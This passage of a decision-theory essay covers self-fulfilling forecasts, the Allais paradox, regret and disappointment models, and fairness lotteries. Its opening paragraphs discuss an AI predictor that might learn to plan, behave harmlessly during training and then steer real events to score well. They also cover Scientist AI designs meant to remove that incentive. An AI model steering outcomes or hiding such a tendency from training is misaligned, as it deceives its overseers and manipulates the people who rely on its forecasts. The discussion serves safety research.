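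In the bank example, suppose the first forecast is 50%. The true chance is then 47.6%, so training lowers the forecast, and it keeps falling until it reaches 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, the true chance is 71.8%, and the forecast rises to 90%. The procedure never compares the scores at 10% and 90%, and it doesn't end at the dishonest 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, several procedures of this type lead to fixed points, and that which one they reach depends on factors such as the starting point. They expect such predictors to be safer because the forecasts are honest and don't result from a search for a predictable world.

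More worryingly, the model might learn to plan. Planning is useful for hard prediction problems, and a model that plans might choose forecasts for their expected score. During training it would behave just like a harmless model, because steering events with its forecasts would be impossible there or wouldn't improve its score. Gradient descent therefore wouldn't select against the tendency, and the model would begin to steer only after people started to use it.

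A sceptic can reply that this assumes the planner is skilled from the start. An early, clumsy version would sometimes sacrifice accuracy for influence during training, and training would weaken whatever had caused the error. Many other habits that appear only after training would also leave the training score unchanged, so we need a reason to expect this one in particular. The reply is a reason to think steering less likely, but it assumes that the early planner makes mistakes that show up in training, and nobody has shown that it must.

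Hudson lists learned planning as one of four ways the problem could arise. The other three are selection by something other than gradient descent, such as competition between companies; a model trained on historical data that then behaves differently where it has influence; and future training methods that don't use gradients.

Much of this debate matters to people who hope to make advanced AI safer by building systems that only answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, and acknowledges that one that maximised its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. In a later paper on the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the training depends only on a fixed dataset and the system's prior beliefs. The effects of its answers never influence its training or the choice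 of later versions.

This removes the reward for steering, but it doesn't settle which honest forecast the system should give when there are several. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests answering with a set of probabilities instead of picking one. For the bank, the set might include 10%, 60% and 90%. The newspaper's readers would learn less from this answer, but the system wouldn't be choosing the outcome for them.

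### A predictor that is indifferent to what happens

In *One path to coherence*, the LessWrong writer porby describes an ideal predictor with none of the scored agent's preferences. It has a utility function over its own outputs, given its inputs, and is indifferent to the state of the world. It narrows its predictions as it gets more information, but has no preference for predicting well.

An agent could have a utility of 1 if it reports the probabilities that its information supports, and 0 otherwise. It gets 1 whether it reports even odds before a flip between A and B or 100% before a certain C. It is therefore indifferent between the flip and C, and a utility function that gives A, B and C the same number represents its ranking of lotteries over them. The utility of an agent that is scored on its predictions also depends on its forecasts, but its best attainable score varies with the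 lottery it faces, so it prefers some lotteries to others.

At the newspaper, all three honest forecasts would have a utility of 1, so the utility function alone doesn't determine which one the predictor gives. porby assumes that the ideal predictor has no preference among them. It gives roughly the forecast it would give if it knew that the result depended on some predictor's output, but not that the output was its own.

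porby doesn't claim that training on prediction naturally produces such a predictor, though it may be possible to get close. Any tendency towards the ideal seems weaker for predictions that influence their own outcomes, because the model has more freedom there. Competition could also work against it, since systems that try to preserve themselves and gain resources would tend to displace those that don't.

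## The Allais paradox and disappointment as part of the outcome

A result can please or disappoint people because of what they expected, even if they never wrote down a forecast. Economists and philosophers have argued about such feelings mostly through a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, but people now often use $1 million and $5 million with the same probabilities.

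| Option | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 99% ticket | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 11% ticket | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% ticket | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Each ticket is named for its chance of winning any prize. The first choice is between the sure million and the 99% ticket, and the second is between the 11% ticket and the 10% ticket. Allais thought a very prudent person could reasonably take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% ticket in the second.

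No utility function over money fits both choices. With prizes in millions, the first one requires

u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0).

Subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

The second choice requires

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0).

Subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves the opposite inequality,

0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1).

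The conflict with independence is easier to see with one more gamble, which has a 10/11 chance of paying $5 million and otherwise pays nothing. The 99% ticket is an 11% chance of this gamble and an 89% chance of $1 million. The 10% ticket is an 11% chance of the same gamble and an 89% chance of nothing. So in both choices, the person is choosing between $1 million and the extra gamble in 11% of cases. By independence, what happens in the other 89% shouldn't affect the choice.

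Allais had two reasons for thinking that a rational person could make these choices. A certain large sum may be worth taking even if the alternative is only slightly risky. And a 1% chance of getting nothing may matter more when it is the only chance of getting nothing than when it raises that chance from 89% to 90%. Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais was arguing about how a rational person may choose. Since the late 1970s, most decision theorists have instead used the example as evidence about how people actually choose.

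### A violation that respects dominance

Someone who turns down the 99% ticket avoids the risk of getting $0 instead of $1 million. The agent that chooses C over the flip has no worse outcome to avoid. Theories that never value a gamble below its worst prize can therefore represent Allais's choices but not the three-outcome pattern.

In Buchak's theory, for example, let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². The 99% ticket is worth

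r(0.99)·1 + r(0.10)·(2 − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901,

which is slightly less than the sure million. The 11% ticket is worth 0.0121 and the 10% ticket 0.02. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would take the 99% ticket, which is worth 1.09 to them. Rank-dependent theories of the same form work equally well.

### How robust the pattern is

People often make the choices Allais had in mind when the lotteries use his probabilities, but much less often when they use others. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 81 earlier experiments in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*. In the 34 that used Allais's probabilities, the share of participants who made his choices was on average 17 percentage points higher than the share who made the opposite pair. In the other 47, the opposite pair was more common by about 3 points.

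McGranaghan and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 2,102 people. Counting choices can mislead, because someone with expected utility preferences can seem to follow Allais's pattern if they make more mistakes in one choice than in the other. The researchers therefore also asked participants how large the bigger prize would have to be to make two options equally good. They varied the chance of winning in the extra gamble, which is 10/11 in Allais's example. At 80% or 90% they found a mild version of his pattern on average, but at 30% a strong reversal.

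People in this experiment were also more willing to give up a sure sum for a mixture of that sum and a gamble than for the gamble alone. This attraction to mixtures is roughly the opposite of what the three-outcome pattern requires. But people differed a lot, and the most common combination of preferences accounted for only 15% of observations. The sure sums were between $9 and $27, so we can't infer much from the results about how people would treat a million dollars. They are still evidence against any theory in which everyone has Allais preferences at all odds.

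### Two kinds of nothing

A person who turns down a sure million and ends up with nothing may feel much worse than someone who takes a long shot and loses. If "nothing" and "nothing after passing up a sure million" are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the choices no longer contradict expected utility theory.

To calculate how large the difference must be, suppose that winning nothing normally has a utility of 0, winning $1 million has a utility of 1, and winning nothing after passing up the sure million has a utility of −D. The person prefers the sure million to the 99% ticket if D is more than 10·u(5) − 11, where u(5) is the utility of $5 million. If u(5) is 1.2, D must be more than 1, so the bad feeling must outweigh the whole value of the million. If u(5) is 1.6, D must be more than 5. The explanation is therefore most plausible for someone to whom the extra $4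 million adds little utility.

The bad feeling might be regret, which comes from comparing a result with what another option would have paid. David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, published theories of regret in 1982. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) check whether regret produces Allais's choices. They imagine an urn with 100 numbered balls, where a single draw determines what every option pays.

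- On balls 1 to 10, the 99% and 10% tickets pay $5 million, and their alternatives pay $1 million.
- On ball 11, both tickets pay nothing, and their alternatives pay $1 million.
- On balls 12 to 100, each ticket pays the same as its alternative.

If ball 11 comes up, the holder of the 99% ticket misses out on a million, and so does the holder of the 10% ticket, because the 11% ticket would have won. The regrets are the same in both choices on every ball. Someone who weighs regrets ball by ball must therefore take either the two safer options or the two riskier ones.

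Loomes and Sugden's theory can produce Allais's choices because it assumes a separate draw for each option. Someone whose 10% ticket loses then feels little regret, since the 11% ticket would probably have lost too. Someone who turns down the sure million and wins nothing feels more regret, since the million would have paid whatever happened. If this is the right explanation, the pattern should disappear when people see that a single draw decides both options.

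Disappointment comes from comparing a lottery's result with the other results it could have had. In a simplified version of a later model by Bell, the value of each prize is its ordinary utility minus a penalty that grows with how far the prize falls below the lottery's average. The average is $1.39 million for the 99% ticket, $500,000 for the 10% ticket and $110,000 for the 11% ticket.

Suppose the utilities are 0, 1 and 1.6, and the penalty is a tenth of the square root of the shortfall in millions. The 99% ticket is then worth about 0.993, less than the sure million. The 10% ticket is worth about 0.096, more than the 11% ticket, which is worth about 0.080. So disappointment can produce both choices.

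About 98% of the expected disappointment from the 99% ticket comes from winning $1 million when the average was $1.39 million. Hardly any comes from the 1% chance of nothing, contrary to what the story of the lost million suggests. If the penalty for disappointment grew with the square of the shortfall, no set of numbers would produce both choices, because the 10% ticket would be too likely to disappoint.

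Baccelli and Mongin also conclude that Bell's model fits the Allais paradox, but they judge each lottery by its worst possible value instead of its average. On their own figures, the 11% ticket ranks higher under that rule, because losing with it is less disappointing than losing with the other ticket.

### Comparing results with expectations

In Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, people compare a result with everything they thought might happen, instead of with a single average. Someone who wins $50 in a lottery that could have paid $0 or $100 feels a gain relative to the $0 and a loss relative to the $100. The utility of a result is its ordinary utility plus these gains and losses, each weighted by the probability of the result it is measured against.

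Let g be the weight on gains and losses, and let l be loss aversion, so that a loss counts l times as much as a gain of the same size. A person who chooses the flip between A and B well in advance comes to expect an even chance of each. With the utilities 3, 2 and 1, there are two cases.

- If the coin gives A, the person feels a gain of 1 compared with B, which they thought had a probability of one half. The result is worth 3 + ½g.
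- If the coin gives B, they feel a loss of 1 compared with A. The result is worth 2 − ½gl.

The average is

V(flip) = 2.5 − ¼g(l − 1).

When A, B or C is certain, it keeps its ordinary utility, because someone who gets exactly what they expected feels no gain or loss. The flip is worth less than B when g(l − 1) is more than 2, and less than C when it is more than 6. With g = 1 and l = 8, for example, A from the flip is worth 3.5 and B from the flip is worth −2. The average is 0.75, so this person has the three-outcome pattern. As with the scored forecaster, preferring C doesn't violate dominance, because one of the flip's enriched outcomes, B from the flip, is worse than C.

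Actual loss aversion seems too low for this. Kőszegi and Rabin call a ratio of two to one the conventional estimate. With l = 2 and g = 1, the flip is worth 2.25, still more than B. If the ratio instead describes the full effect of losing and gaining money, including the ordinary utility of the money, then l is 3 when g = 1, and the flip is worth exactly as much as B. For the flip to be worth less than C, the full effect of a loss would have to be more than four times that of a gain. McGranaghan and colleagues say that economists usually assume g(l − 1) is between 0 and 1.

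For other prizes and odds, the pattern needs less loss aversion. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, prove that with g = 1 the model respects dominance only if l is between 0 and 2. They note that many applications set l at 2 or more. If l is 2.5, a gamble with a 10% chance of A and otherwise B is worth 1.965, so the person would rather have B, or an outcome very slightly worse than B, for certain.

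The model also predicts that the pattern depends on when people choose. Suppose the person with g = 1 and l = 8 has long expected C and, just before the draw, gets a surprise offer of the flip. Both prizes are now gains, so the flip is worth 4 and they take it. If they had known the offer was coming, they would have foreseen accepting it and so would have expected the flip, which is worth only 0.75 to someone who expects it. They would therefore be better off committing to C early, and would give up as much as 0.25 of utility to do so.

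Some evidence suggests that expectations matter. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study of the game show *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants rejected better offers after a few rounds of bad news. McGranaghan and colleagues' results fit the model less well. With ordinary loss aversion, the model predicts Allais's pattern at all odds and a dislike of mixtures, but they found neither. However, the version of the model used here assumes that people have time to get used to a choice before learning its result, and their participants may not have had that time.

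### Pettigrew and Buchak on risk attitudes

With g(l − 1) = 1, Kőszegi and Rabin's model ranks every lottery exactly as Buchak's theory does with r(p) = p². Both value the flip at 2.25, and both produce Allais's choices with the utilities we used. More generally, Masatlioglu and Raymond show that Kőszegi and Rabin's model is also a rank-dependent theory whenever it respects dominance. In their model, the person has feelings about the results and averages their utilities, while in Buchak's theory the person has no such feelings and gives the worse results more weight.

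The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility theory can accommodate all the preferences that Buchak's theory allows. His post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) discusses redescribing the outcomes. His construction treats the same prize from two different lotteries as two outcomes and includes the person's attitude to risk in the utilities of those outcomes.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, says that any such strategy faces a dilemma. If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like and give them any utilities, the same choices fit many utility functions and any probabilities. She had argued that if we restrict the descriptions or the utilities enough to prevent this, no consistent assignment of utilities is left. She accepts that Pettigrew has found one, but objects to the numbers it gives.

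The flip shows the difficulty with Pettigrew's method, which gives B, the worse prize, a higher utility than A. With r(½) = ¼, B contributes 2·¾ = 1.5 to the flip's value and A contributes 3·¼ = 0.75. The method divides each contribution by the outcome's probability, so B from the flip has a utility of 3 and A from the flip has a utility of 1.5. Their average is 2.25, which is the flip's value.

Subtracting 2 from the original utilities changes no preference between lotteries. A now has utility 1 and B has utility 0, and the same method gives 0.5 to A from the flip and 0 to B from the flip, which reverses their order. Buchak concludes that if there is a fact about how the person ranks these finer outcomes, Pettigrew's utilities can't represent it. She thinks they mix up two attitudes that her theory separates: how much someone values a prize and how much weight they give to the worse results.

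Kőszegi and Rabin's model with g = 1 and l = 2 avoids this reversal. It gives 3.5 to A from the flip and 1 to B from the flip. These also average 2.25, and their order stays the same whatever we subtract from the original utilities. We could also take 0.25 from each prize, which gives 2.75 and 1.75. But then several assignments fit the same choices between lotteries, which is the other half of Buchak's dilemma. To decide between them, we need to know more about the person, such as whether losing the flip would really disappoint them.

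Pettigrew has a separate argument for maximising expected utility, which treats the value a person gives an option as an estimate of the utility it will yield. Buchak illustrates this with two bets on a fair coin, one on heads and one on tails, and a third option that always pays 50. Each bet pays 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses. An expected utility maximiser values all three options at 50. Someone with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25 and the third option at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors total 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second.

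Buchak points out that this person's estimates are worse but their choices needn't be, since they never choose an option that is certain to turn out worse than another. A defender could add that the 25 is meant as a measure of how good the whole bet is to someone who cares more about its worse result, not as an estimate. Such a person can agree that the bet pays 50 on average.

### When a redescription explains the choices

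Baccelli and Mongin make three objections to the usual redescription of Allais's choices. First, it is incomplete, because it adds a bad feeling to one outcome but not to the others that should have one. Second, it ignores the theories of regret and disappointment that economists have worked out. Third, it saves the independence axiom only trivially. Once the two zeros count as different outcomes, the axiom no longer connects the two choices, so it permits Allais's answers without giving any reason for them.

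They propose to develop each redescription into a full theory and check whether it both preserves the axiom and implies the puzzling choices. For the Allais paradox, they find that neither redescription can do both. Regret, compared ball by ball, preserves the axiom but doesn't imply the choices, while disappointment implies them but violates the axiom. Redescription works better for the Ellsberg paradox, in which people avoid bets whose odds they don't know, but there it changes the possible states of the world as well as the outcomes.

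Whether disappointment violates the independence axiom depends on what counts as an outcome. The person in Kőszegi and Rabin's model violates independence for lotteries over money, but averages utilities when each outcome is a pair of a prize and an expectation. This doesn't quite make the axiom trivial again, though Baccelli and Mongin could argue that it does. A person's expectation can differ from the true odds, as it did when the flip was offered as a surprise. The utilities that explain why a person turns down the flip in advance also predict that they will accept it as a surprise, and an experiment could prove this wrong.

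Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, give a further argument against assigning the two zeros different utilities. Suppose the 99% and 10% tickets are each played in two stages, with an 11% chance of reaching the extra gamble. A person who reaches that gamble and loses has missed the same $5 million with either ticket. What the first stage might have paid is in the past, so Mongin and Baccelli see no reason for the person to be more disappointed with one ticket than with the other.

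This argument would be convincing if people's expectations adjusted at once. But the holder of the 99% ticket began the day almost sure of becoming rich, unlike the holder of the 10% ticket. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, people compare results with what they expected some time earlier, so the first stage can still affect how they feel after the second.

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks the disagreement is largely verbal. Economists want to predict demand from a utility function over goods and money, whereas philosophers want a general account of how people should pursue whatever goals they have. For the philosophers' purpose, an outcome has to include everything the person cares about, so a list of sums of money is not a complete description. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can then fit expected utility, since someone's only goal might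 be to behave in exactly that way.

Schwarz also rejects limits on how finely we may describe outcomes, including the philosopher John Broome's rule that two outcomes differ only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Someone with an irrational preference between two outcomes that the rule treats as the same would still choose the one they prefer and pay for it. Schwarz thinks we should say that this person maximises utility and has an unreasonable desire, instead of excluding the desire from their utility function by definition.

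Part of the dispute remains even if everyone uses words as Schwarz does. Baccelli and Mongin report the philosopher James Dreier's observation that we can always credit someone with an unusual preference that would make their choices rational, but the person may not have it. If someone takes the sure million and the 10% ticket, expects no disappointment or regret, and says they care only about the money, a finer description of the outcomes would misrepresent their reasons. Buchak thinks such a person can be rational, but a defender of expected utility must say they are making a mistake.

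People who make Allais's choices may also care about the chances themselves. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley examine the thesis that once we know whether something has happened, it shouldn't matter to us how likely it was. They prove that anyone who accepts this thesis, and whose degrees of belief match the known chances, must value lotteries linearly, as expected utility theory requires. So if people who make Allais's choices believe the stated odds, how likely a result was must matter to them even after it has happened.

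## The mother with one treat and fairness as part of the outcome

The probability of a result can also matter because of somebody else's chances. The best-known example comes from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either one directly.

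Suppose that some utility function u over who gets the treat represents these preferences. Since she is indifferent between the children, u(Abigail) = u(Benjamin). The toss then has an expected utility of

½·u(Abigail) + ½·u(Benjamin) = u(Abigail),

so she should be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the treat to Abigail. She prefers to toss, so no utility function over who gets the treat fits. None fits a mother who slightly favours Abigail but still prefers to toss, either, because the average of two numbers is never more than the larger one.

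This reverses the three-outcome pattern. There the flip ranks below both of its prizes, and here it ranks above both. If p is Abigail's chance of winning, the mother might have the value function

V(p) = 1 + 2p(1 − p),

which gives 1 to handing the treat to either child and 1.5 to a fair toss. Both patterns violate betweenness, and the mother also violates the mirror image of dominance. Suppose she values Abigail getting the treat and a sticker at 1.1. She still prefers to toss for the treat alone, although both possible results of the toss are worse than the treat with the sticker. Formally, she is as odd as the agent that prefers C to the flip, but she seems much more reasonable.

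The economist Peter Diamond had used a similar case against Harsanyi, who argued that a social planner should rank policies by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) restates Diamond's example with two people and two policies, one giving them utilities of 1 and 0 and the other 0 and 1. With equal weights, each policy has a sum of 1, and so does a coin flip between them. The planner must therefore be indifferent, but Diamond thought the flip was better because it gives both people a chance (*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, 1967). He accepted independence for an individual's own choices but not for a society's, since a society may also care about how it reached a result.

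### What makes the toss better

John Broome's account of fairness explains the mother's preference. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) summarises it with the example of one kidney and two patients who have waited equally long and are alike in every other relevant way. Fairness gives each patient some claim to the kidney, but only one can have it. A lottery at least gives them equal chances. If one claim is stronger, Broome proposes weighting the lottery in its favour, so a mother who thought Benjamin had earned the treat a little more should give him a better than even chance.

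*Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives three other reasons why an arbitrator with one item to give away might want to flip a coin. The people involved may care about the procedure, in which case the arbitrator can prefer a public flip without violating expected utility theory. The arbitrator may be indifferent and need a way to break the tie. Or the coin may stop a biased arbitrator from favouring someone. The paper holds that a rational arbitrator who was impartial and tossed the coin in secret couldn't strictly prefer the flip.

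Tie-breaking can't explain why a mother would give something up to be able to toss a coin, but the other two reasons might. On Broome's account, even a secret toss is fairer than no toss, because Benjamin had an even chance. Anyone who sees no point in a secret toss probably cares more about the children's feelings or the mother's impartiality than about chances.

There is some evidence that people do care about chances. In *Fairness, risk preferences and independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) cite several experiments and the use of military draft lotteries. They also give an example that doesn't depend on indifference. Suppose someone would rather have $8 while another person gets $5 than have $7 each. Now a coin is flipped. Heads gives them $1,000 and the other person nothing, and tails gives whichever of the first two divisions they chose beforehand. They may now choose $7 each, because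 the heads outcome is already so unfair. Independence rules this out, since the heads outcome is the same whichever division they choose.

### Whether to toss again

Suppose the coin lands heads and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving the treat to Abigail, and asks her to toss again. If she agrees, she will have to agree after every later toss too, and neither child will ever get the treat. With the value function above, she would pay a fee worth 0.1 for each new toss.

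Machina's mother refuses to toss again because Benjamin has had his chance. The argument for tossing again assumes that she should judge her remaining options as if the first toss had never happened. Machina, following the economist Peter Hammond, calls this assumption consequentialism and says it is essentially independence applied over time. Someone who rejects independence has no reason to accept consequentialism, and can hold that a risk still matters after the person who bore it has lost. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) finds this reply quite compelling.

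*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) presents a similar point as a dilemma for critics. If an agent values a chance for its own sake, its later choices may serve what it values, so they don't show that it is irrational. If it values chances only for the outcomes they lead to, it can avoid the bad sequences of choices without changing its preferences over lotteries.

The mother carries out her original plan, as a resolute agent would, but she doesn't have to act against her current preferences to do so. After the toss, she wants Abigail to have the treat because Abigail won it fairly. The agent with the three-outcome pattern had no comparable reason to turn down A after heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if an agent cares about honouring an earlier commitment, its later preferences should reflect this. The mother's do, which raises the question of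 what she has now that she wouldn't have had without the toss.

### Describing how the child got the treat

A first attempt might be to include both children's shares in the outcome, so that the mother can care about inequality. Many economic models of fairness do this, but Fudenberg and Levine show that it isn't enough. In a model by Fehr and Schmidt, a person who gets m while another gets y has the utility

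m − α·max(y − m, 0) − β·max(m − y, 0),

where α measures the dislike of having less than the other person and β the dislike of having more. Let α be 0.8 and β be 0.6. Getting $1 while the other person gets nothing is worth 0.4, and the reverse is worth −0.8. The expected utility of a coin flip for the dollar is −0.2, so this person would rather just take it.

One can instead apply the formula to each person's average income. Both people expect 50 cents from the flip, so the flip is worth 0.5, which is more than either result. But a flip that gives either both people $1 or both nothing has the same value, because the averages are the same. Many people would prefer to share the other person's luck, good or bad, and this version of the model can't represent that.

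What the outcomes are missing is the draw. For the mother, there should be four outcomes instead of two.

| How the child gets the treat | Abigail gets it | Benjamin gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Without a draw | 1 | 1 |
| After a fair draw | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The toss now has an expected utility of 1.5, while giving Abigail the treat without a toss has a utility of 1. Adding a sticker to the treat raises that only to 1.1, so the toss is still better. Preferring the toss no longer violates dominance, because each of its possible results is also better than the treat with a sticker. Once Abigail has won, giving her the treat has a utility of 1.5. A second toss would have an expected utility of at most 1.5 minus the fee, and probably less, since it would be unfair to take back what Abigail had won. So the mother tosses once and hands over the treat, as Machina said she would, and she maximises expected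 utility throughout.

### Lotteries that cannot occur

If the outcomes include the draw, the theorem requires the agent to rank some lotteries that can't occur, as it did with "soup after an hour of not knowing". This is easiest to see in Savage's version of expected utility theory, where an option assigns an outcome to each state of the world. Any such assignment counts as an option, including those in the last two rows of this table.

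| Option | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss for the treat | Abigail, after a fair draw | Benjamin, after a fair draw |
| Give it to Abigail | Abigail, without a draw | Abigail, without a draw |
| First impossible option | Abigail, after a fair draw | Abigail, after a fair draw |
| Second impossible option | Abigail, without a draw | Benjamin, without a draw |

In the first impossible option, Abigail gets the treat however the coin lands. Benjamin then has no chance of winning, so the draw isn't fair and neither result can match its description in the table. In the second, the coin determines who gets the treat, so there is a draw after all.

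Broome, who discusses the impossible options in *Weighing Goods* (1991), calls the requirement to rank all such assignments the rectangular field assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this assumption becomes less plausible as the outcomes become more detailed, yet Savage's other axioms are plausible only if the outcomes are detailed. It is hard to see why a rational agent should have preferences about self-contradictory options, but the theorem doesn't apply without them.

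The theorem needs the mother's ranking of the impossible options to determine her utilities. Suppose she ranks only the possible options, which are the fair toss and giving the treat to either child. We could then replace the two values of 1.5 with 8 for Abigail winning the draw and −5 for Benjamin winning it. The average is still 1.5, so these numbers fit her choices equally well, even though they imply that Benjamin winning would be a disaster. To rule them out, we would need to know how she ranks getting "Abigail, after a fair draw" for certain, which is the first impossible option.

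The problem wouldn't arise if she cared only about whether the children believed the draw was fair. She could use a two-headed coin without telling them, and Abigail would then be certain to get the treat after a draw that seemed fair. Adding the scored agent's forecasts to the outcomes avoided the problem in the same way, since an experimenter could attach any forecast to any outcome. But the problem remains if the mother cares about Benjamin's actual chances, because a two-headed coin gives him none.

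We could also question her after the toss. If the coin has landed heads, "Abigail, after a fair draw" is certain, and she can say how much she would pay to stop the dog from eating the treat. If she would pay the same amount after tails, 8 and −5 can't be right. This helps only with outcomes that share the same past, because once she has tossed the coin, she can no longer choose an outcome without a draw.

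A more thorough solution is to use a different theory. In the version of expected utility theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, agents rank propositions, which are statements that may be true or false. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if it were true. For the mother,

Des(toss) = ½·Des(toss and Abigail wins) + ½·Des(toss and Benjamin wins).

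The mother can't choose to make Abigail win a fair toss, but she can judge how good it would be to learn that Abigail had won one. Agents in this theory rank only propositions that they consider possible, so she doesn't have to rank either of the impossible options. Instead of independence, the theory has an axiom called averaging: if two propositions can't both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true ranks between them.

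The drawback is that preferences no longer determine a single set of probabilities. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences but differ on which of two events is more likely. Economists who want to infer beliefs from choices find this troubling, but it matters less here, since everyone knows the odds of a fair coin.

Bradley and Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's theory to statements about what would have happened. The mother can then value an outcome in which Abigail gets the treat but Benjamin would have got it had the coin landed tails. This defines "after a fair draw" without requiring anyone to imagine a fair draw that only Abigail could win.

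### Broome's test and Dreier's answer

If the mother may distinguish a treat after a draw from a treat without one, we need to know what other distinctions people may make. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences go round in a circle. Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. With two ways of staying at home, his ranking is

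home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering,

from best to worst, and the circle is gone.

Maurice's explanation makes sense, but anyone with circular preferences could split an outcome in the same way. Transitivity would then rule out no pattern of choices. Broome sees two ways to prevent this. One is the test that Schwarz rejects, under which outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The other lets people split outcomes however they like but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes when nothing makes a preference between them rational.

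The mother passes easily, since fairness is a good reason to prefer a treat won in a draw. A mother fails if she prefers tossing a silver coin to tossing a copper one and can give no reason for it. The agent that prefers C to the flip passes only if it is rational to care that B came from a draw. Disappointment might make it rational, but a bare dislike of draws probably wouldn't.

Either remedy requires us to judge some preferences irrational even if they are consistent with the person's other preferences. Many decision theorists want to avoid such judgments because they follow David Hume in holding that a set of preferences can be irrational for being inconsistent, but a single preference can't be irrational for having the wrong object. Broome argues that this position is unstable. Unless we limit how people may distinguish outcomes, the consistency requirements don't restrict what anyone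 may choose in practice, but setting such limits means judging some single preferences irrational.

James Dreier tries to defend the Humean position by asking Maurice about a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and staying at home after turning down a visit to Rome. If Maurice prefers staying at home, he cares about what he turned down, and his preferences are consistent. If he doesn't care about this, or had never noticed that his preferences run in a circle, he is irrational. Dreier doesn't need to say whether anyone ought to care about looking like a coward.

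We can ask the mother the same sort of question. If she says that Abigail getting the treat after a fair draw is no better than Abigail getting it without one, she has no basis for preferring the toss. Likewise, an agent has no basis for preferring C to the flip if it says that B is the same to it with or without a draw. But Dreier's answer relies on preferences about choices that can't arise, so someone who objects to the impossible options in the table can't use it. Dreier accepts such preferences and has argued that the impossible options are not an important problem.

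Mamou objects that Dreier's question can give the wrong verdict. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice for a different reason: being in Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. She needs to distinguish two ways of visiting Rome, with and without the option of staying at home. She may well prefer mountaineering over turning down Rome to stay at home, and so fail the question even though her preferences seem reasonable. Alanis has the same reason as Mauricette but happens to prefer turning down Rome to stay at home over mountaineering. She passes, although that preference has nothing to do with why her preferences are circular. Dreier could ask about every such comparison, but Mamou thinks this demands too much of people who face many options.

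Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes the description of a choice captures everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory should explain which descriptions do. This seems right about the mother, since the calculation with four outcomes shows that her preferences fit expected utility if the draw matters to her, but doesn't show that it does. Schwarz also quotes Gustafsson's variant of Broome's test, which treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. This variant is hard to apply to the mother, since she can't choose to have "Abigail, after a fair draw" for certain.

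### Giving up independence for the sake of fairness

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant keeps the descriptions of the outcomes short and rejects independence instead. In his example, the agent is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. They decide that if he doesn't get the job, they will move to Atlanta, because the chance of California has already favoured Bob.

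Garrabrant's rule calculates each person's expected utility for a lottery, then takes the geometric mean of the results. For two people with equal weight, this is the square root of the product. With these utilities, the rule produces the couple's choices.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

Without the job, Atlanta is worth √(1 · 0.1), or about 0.32, and Boston is worth √(0.5 · 0.3), or about 0.39. With an 80% chance of California, falling back on Atlanta gives Alice 0.6 and Bob 0.82, for a value of about 0.70. Falling back on Boston gives them 0.5 and 0.86, for a value of about 0.66. Adding the chance of California switches their preference from Boston to Atlanta, which violates independence.

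Suppose Bob doesn't get the job, and someone offers to let the couple move to Boston for a penny. They decline because they still count Bob's lost chance at California. Garrabrant calls this being updateless. They know California is no longer possible, but they keep to the plan that was best before they found out. They would do so even if they had never discussed the plan and had to work out afterwards what they would have agreed to.

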